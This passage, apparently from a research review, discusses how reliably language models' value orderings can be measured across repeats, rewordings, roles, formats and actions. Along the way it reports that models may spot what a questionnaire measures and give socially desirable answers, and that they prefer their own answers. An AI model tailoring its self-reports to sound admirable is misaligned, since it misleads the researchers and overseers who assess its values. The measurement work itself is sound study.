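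The rankings of the two smaller Qwen models hardly varied at either temperature, and those of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview hardly varied at 0. Zheng and colleagues call these cases degenerate. Their main measure compares how statements move together across runs with the human pattern, so it needs some variation. Perfect repetition is also weak evidence of a preference, because a model that always listed the statements by their ID numbers would score 1.000 too. Repeatable rankings did not resemble the human ones more closely either. At temperature 0, the correlation with the human pattern was −0.03 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.11 for GPT-5.1.

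### How far noise lowers a correlation

Suppose each of two measurements consists of a true score for every value plus independent noise. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from the true scores, and it equals the expected correlation between two independent repeats. Noise then lowers the correlation between the measurements:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

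Noise in the measurements weakens the observed correlation. Dividing that correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities corrects for this, a method Charles Spearman published in 1904. Averaging repeated answers also reduces the noise. If one answer has reliability r, the mean of k answers has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

In the 20 invented rankings, two single answers have an average Spearman correlation of 0.54, so the mean ranks from all 20 have a reliability of about 0.96. A researcher who compared one answer from each of two prompts would therefore expect a correlation of only 0.54, even if the wording made no difference. With 20 answers from each prompt, the expected figure would be 0.96. (With only four values, any one such correlation is very rough.)

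GPT-5.1's single rankings were the least repeatable in the Q-sort study, but by the same calculation the mean of ten has a reliability of about 0.90. Rewording the prompt was a much bigger problem. In a small check, Zheng and colleagues took three rankings from GPT-5.1 for each wording and compared the mean profiles. The mean of three rankings has a reliability of about 0.74, so the profiles should correlate at about 0.74 if wording has no effect. The observed correlations were 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7, or 0.13 and 0.41 after correcting for unreliability. If the temperature setting does nothing in this model, both figures estimate the same quantity, and the difference between them shows how imprecise the check is. Even so, both corrected correlations are far below the value of 1 expected if wording has no effect.

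This result comes from one model ranking a very long list. By contrast, *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across rewordings, but many of the outcomes were far apart in value, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

Reliability also depends on what the researcher counts as noise. Repeating one prompt measures reliability only for that prompt. *GYROval* cites Žatuchin's analysis of a broader reliability coefficient, which also counts variation from other parts of the test design as noise. Increasing the number of repeats from 1 to 20 raised this coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

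### Roles, persuasion and pressure

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, distinguish two kinds of stability taken from psychology. Rank-order stability concerns whether one individual keeps valuing tradition more than another does. Within-person (ipsative) stability, the kind relevant to a value ordering, concerns whether a single individual keeps valuing tradition more than benevolence. They gave 21 models, all now obsolete, a questionnaire after short conversations on unrelated topics such as chess or grammar. For models without an assigned role, the within-model correlation between topics was 0.84 for the most stable, a version of Mixtral, and 0.47 for the largest Llama 2 chat model.

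*GYROval* tested the first kind of stability. The order of its 20 models on each cultural scale stayed the same across roles and topics, and the order of 11 of them stayed the same across two languages and two temperatures, even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. This does not establish an ordering of the scales within any model. If a new role raised every model's score on one scale and lowered it on another, the order of the models on each scale could stay the same while the order of the two scales within a model reversed.

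Deliberate attempts to change a model's ranking often succeed. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried six methods on eight models: direct instruction, rubrics, examples, scenarios, persuasion and personas. Scenarios worked best, and large models' rankings changed much more than small models' did. Two older studies found more stability. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024), personas changed individual answers but rarely produced fundamentally different ones. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) found the same average hierarchy of values under five prompts, but the average covers many simulated people, so individual profiles could still vary. If large models respond more to context, as the 2026 results suggest, the older findings may not apply to current systems.

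*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to the PVQ-40 questionnaire with their answers to dilemmas. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The PVQ-40 describes 40 people who each care about one of Schwartz's ten basic values and asks how similar the respondent is to each person. Each dilemma set two opposed values against each other, such as security and self-direction in a plan for total data surveillance to prevent terrorism. GPT-4o wrote the dilemma questions from 36 scenarios and scored how strongly each answer expressed a value, from 1 to 6. The researchers then subtracted each model's own average so that only relative priorities counted.

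| Value | Mean shift from questionnaire to dilemmas | Models that shifted this way |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 |

The models split more evenly on the other four values. Across all ten values, an average of 7.8 models shifted in the majority direction. If each direction were a coin flip, the average would be about 6.2, so the shifts have a common pattern.

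Part of that pattern could come from the design. The questionnaire scores are the models' own ratings, while the dilemma scores are GPT-4o's judgments of longer answers. Each value is also set against only some of the others. Self-direction is set against security, conformity and tradition but never universalism, so its rise may partly reflect which values it was paired with.

The same study then added instructions to the dilemmas. Compared with a neutral prompt, models expressed a value more strongly when asked to argue for its side and less strongly when asked to argue for the other side. This held for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. The study also instructed GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat a single value as supreme, and that value came first in all 20 tests, even when it was power or hedonism, which both models ranked in the last two places by default.

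A model changing its ordering when instructed to is weak evidence against a default ordering. A person who can argue either side of a debate may still have a view. The default orderings of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max were similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87.

Time pressure is a better test because it doesn't name a preferred value. When told to make an immediate and binding choice, all ten models gave more priority to security (+0.58 on average) and less to hedonism (−0.47). Three versions of the pressure prompt produced similar shifts in Qwen3-Max (mean correlation 0.835), so the effect did not come from one particular wording. But the prompt also warned that delay would cause systemic failure, which is a reason to favour security, so even a model with fixed priorities could answer differently.

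When the prompt invited criticism of a value, all ten models still assessed universalism and self-direction neutrally or favourably on average. Every model assessed six other values negatively, including achievement and tradition.

### The same model in several formats

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaire answers with the text that eight open models are likely to write. They used 104 questions that people had asked chatbots or advice forums, each with five prepared answers. An earlier study had linked these answers to values by asking 681 people how closely each answer matched their own thinking. Song and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would write each answer, then averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for each value.

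The orderings of ten values from two questionnaires, the PVQ-40 and a shorter version, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.74. The ordering from answer probabilities had an average correlation of 0.31 with the first questionnaire and 0.28 with the second. Results for single models ranged from −0.08 for the smaller Qwen3 model to 0.72 for the larger Qwen 2.5 model. With ten values, two random orderings often have a correlation of 0.3 or more in either direction, so the averages are more informative than any one model's figure.

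Noise is unlikely to explain the gap. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.74 and the answer probabilities are equally reliable, correcting for noise raises the correlation from 0.31 to 0.42 (0.31/0.74). The true correlation could be 1 only if the probability-based ordering had a reliability of about 0.13, which would make it almost entirely noise. Long answers also have lower probabilities, which could penalise values whose prepared answers are long. Dividing by length changed some of the correlations, but the gap remained statistically significant.

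Song and colleagues suggest that questionnaire items make the value they measure obvious, so a model can recognise it and give a socially desirable answer. When they rewrote the items to make the value less obvious, answers about the same value became less consistent. People's questionnaire scores, by contrast, did help predict which of the prepared answers they would identify with.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 configurations of open models on 5,144 situations from four existing datasets. For each situation, the model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs in both orders, and wrote its own answer. Only 17 configurations produced enough valid output for a full comparison, largely because 15 of the 35 had not been trained to follow instructions.

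| Orderings compared | Configurations or models | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two questionnaires (Song and colleagues) | 8 | 0.74 |
| Ratings and paired choices (Chetvergov and colleagues) | 17 | 0.73 |
| Paired choices and free text (Chetvergov and colleagues) | 17 | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text (Chetvergov and colleagues) | 17 | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and answer probabilities (Song and colleagues) | 8 | 0.31 |
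| Questionnaire and free text (Chetvergov and colleagues) | 14 | 0.04 |

The figures from Song and colleagues are means, and those from *STONIC* are medians. Conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the free text. Power ranked last in both the choices and the free text.

The free-text figures are the hardest to interpret because a program has to decide which values an answer expresses. One scoring program found no value in almost half of the answers, while others found at least one value in 97% of them. Three human annotators agreed only moderately on a sample of 200. Ratings and choices avoid part of this problem because both concern the same prepared responses with the same value labels. An error in a label therefore affects both orderings alike and can even raise their correlation. Averaging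 thousands of texts removes random scoring errors, but a program that detects security too often would still distort the free-text ordering. The correction for unreliability can't fix that kind of error, and it can't be applied here anyway because the study took only one sample per question, at temperature 0, and reliability can't be estimated without repeats.

Value orderings inferred from short and long answers also disagree. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman with a terminal illness should announce it on social media. In the short format, the model chose an action, and the researchers estimated its preferences among 301 values from those choices. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values it preferred most, and each value was scored by the position of its first argument. For five models with 7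 to 9 billion parameters, the short-format preferences and the scores from ten arguments had a correlation of at most about 0.2. Limited tests on two older models of about 70 billion parameters gave even lower correlations. Scores from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with scores from 5. The order of arguments may partly follow conventions of essay writing, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the model's preferences changed.

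Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions can also shift priorities in a consistent direction. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu et al., 2026) found that models gave less support to protective values such as harmlessness, and more to personal values such as user autonomy, when the questions were open-ended.

One disagreement between formats has a well-known human counterpart. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one but ask a higher price to sell the second. Language models do the same. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview chose between such gambles and, in separate conversations, put a price on each. Let q be the share of choices that favour the safer gamble and r the share of price comparisons that do. A random choice and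 a random price comparison then disagree with probability

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r.

This rate can be high even when q and r are equal. The difference between q and r is more informative, because it is the smallest rate of disagreement compatible with the two shares. At the lowest reasoning settings, the four models had an average disagreement rate of 48.4%, and at least 34.2 percentage points of that could not be noise in this sense. At the highest settings, the figures were 30.7% and 27.1 points. Most of the disagreement followed the human pattern. Some of the gambles had nearly equal expected winnings, so a small effect of the format could decide between them.

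### From stated values to actions

Studies that compare values with actions mostly use described actions, which the model selects or rates but does not carry out. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) collected 14,800 such actions across 12 cultures and 11 social topics for *Mind the Value-Action Gap*. They found substantial mismatches between models' stated values and their actions, which varied widely in size between scenarios and models. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) reports that the gap persists when models reason explicitly.

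Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, measured values from token probabilities, the probability of whole sequences and written answers. All three measures varied widely when they changed the prompt without changing its meaning, and correlated only weakly with preferences among actions. *GYROval* puts these correlations at about 0.1 to 0.3, with some below zero. It also reports that Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between values and donations in a simulated task.

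We should expect a weak correlation between measured values and actions if each decision depends on much besides values. Suppose, for illustration, that the value measure has a reliability of 0.7 and the action measure only 0.2. Correcting for unreliability would then raise an observed correlation of 0.2 to 0.2/√0.14, or about 0.53. A researcher would have to measure the actual reliabilities by repeating the decisions in varied situations. Averaging over many decisions would raise the observed correlation directly.

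*Mind the Gap* points out that the measured gap also depends on whether the study forces a choice between two options. The Bradley-Terry strengths that Tim fitted to ordinary answers predicted some behaviour in longer conversations, but inconsistently.

The clearest continuity in *STONIC* was that models preferred their own answers, which had little to do with value profiles. After writing an answer, a model later chose between it and a prepared one, with the pair shown in both orders. On a scale from −1 (always the prepared answer) to 1 (always its own), the median was 0.79. This preference often held even when the values in a model's free text differed from those in its other choices. Decisions can therefore be consistent without a value ordering that explains them, although the models may simply favour text in their own style.

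### Several orderings, or one ordering measured badly?

These results may mean that a language model has no single ordering. Zhang and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue that researchers should treat a model as a diverse population instead of one person, because it learned from the writing of many people. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compare a model to a quantum system that holds many possible priorities until a context selects one. On this view, a model has a different ordering in each context, and researchers should study how context changes it.

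The other possible explanation is that the measurements are too noisy or measure different things. A rating measures how good a response seems by itself, while a choice measures what the model would give up for it. A model could rate honesty and care equally highly and still choose care whenever they conflict, without any contradiction.

If noise causes the differences between formats, all the formats could still share a single ordering, which more data would reveal. If the formats measure different things, each has its own ordering, which brings the second reading close to the first. The two readings then differ only on whether the changes between formats are regular enough to predict. The shifts between questionnaires and dilemmas were fairly regular across ten models. Song and colleagues found few such regularities, but in all eight of their models hedonism ranked lower, and power higher,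 in the answer probabilities than in the main questionnaire.

The correlations for GPT-5.1's rewordings and for questionnaires against answer probabilities both stay low after correction for noise, so noise alone does not explain them. But the correction assumes that errors in different measurements are independent. If two questionnaires agree because a model gives socially desirable answers to both, 0.74 overstates how reliably they measure its values, and the corrected correlation of 0.42 is too low. *GYROval* cites work by Meyer and colleagues on 56 models and 29 questionnaires, in which models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. An ordering cancels out a uniform tendency to agree, but not a tendency to endorse whatever sounds admirable. The correction is also unstable when reliability is low. For example, it turns an observed correlation of 0.3 between measures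 with reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.25 into 1.10, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

A better experiment would combine the matched situations of *STONIC*, which took no repeats, with the repeated sampling of the Q-sort study, which used one format. A researcher could put the same values into two formats, write ten wordings for each, and sample every wording ten times. Comparing the orderings from two halves of a format's wordings gives a reliability that counts both wording and sampling as noise. If the correlation between formats, corrected for unreliability, is close to 1, one ordering describes both. If it is low although each format is reliable, the model has a separate ordering for each. If the halves of a single format disagree, there is no stable ordering to compare, and more repeats of the same prompts will not produce one.
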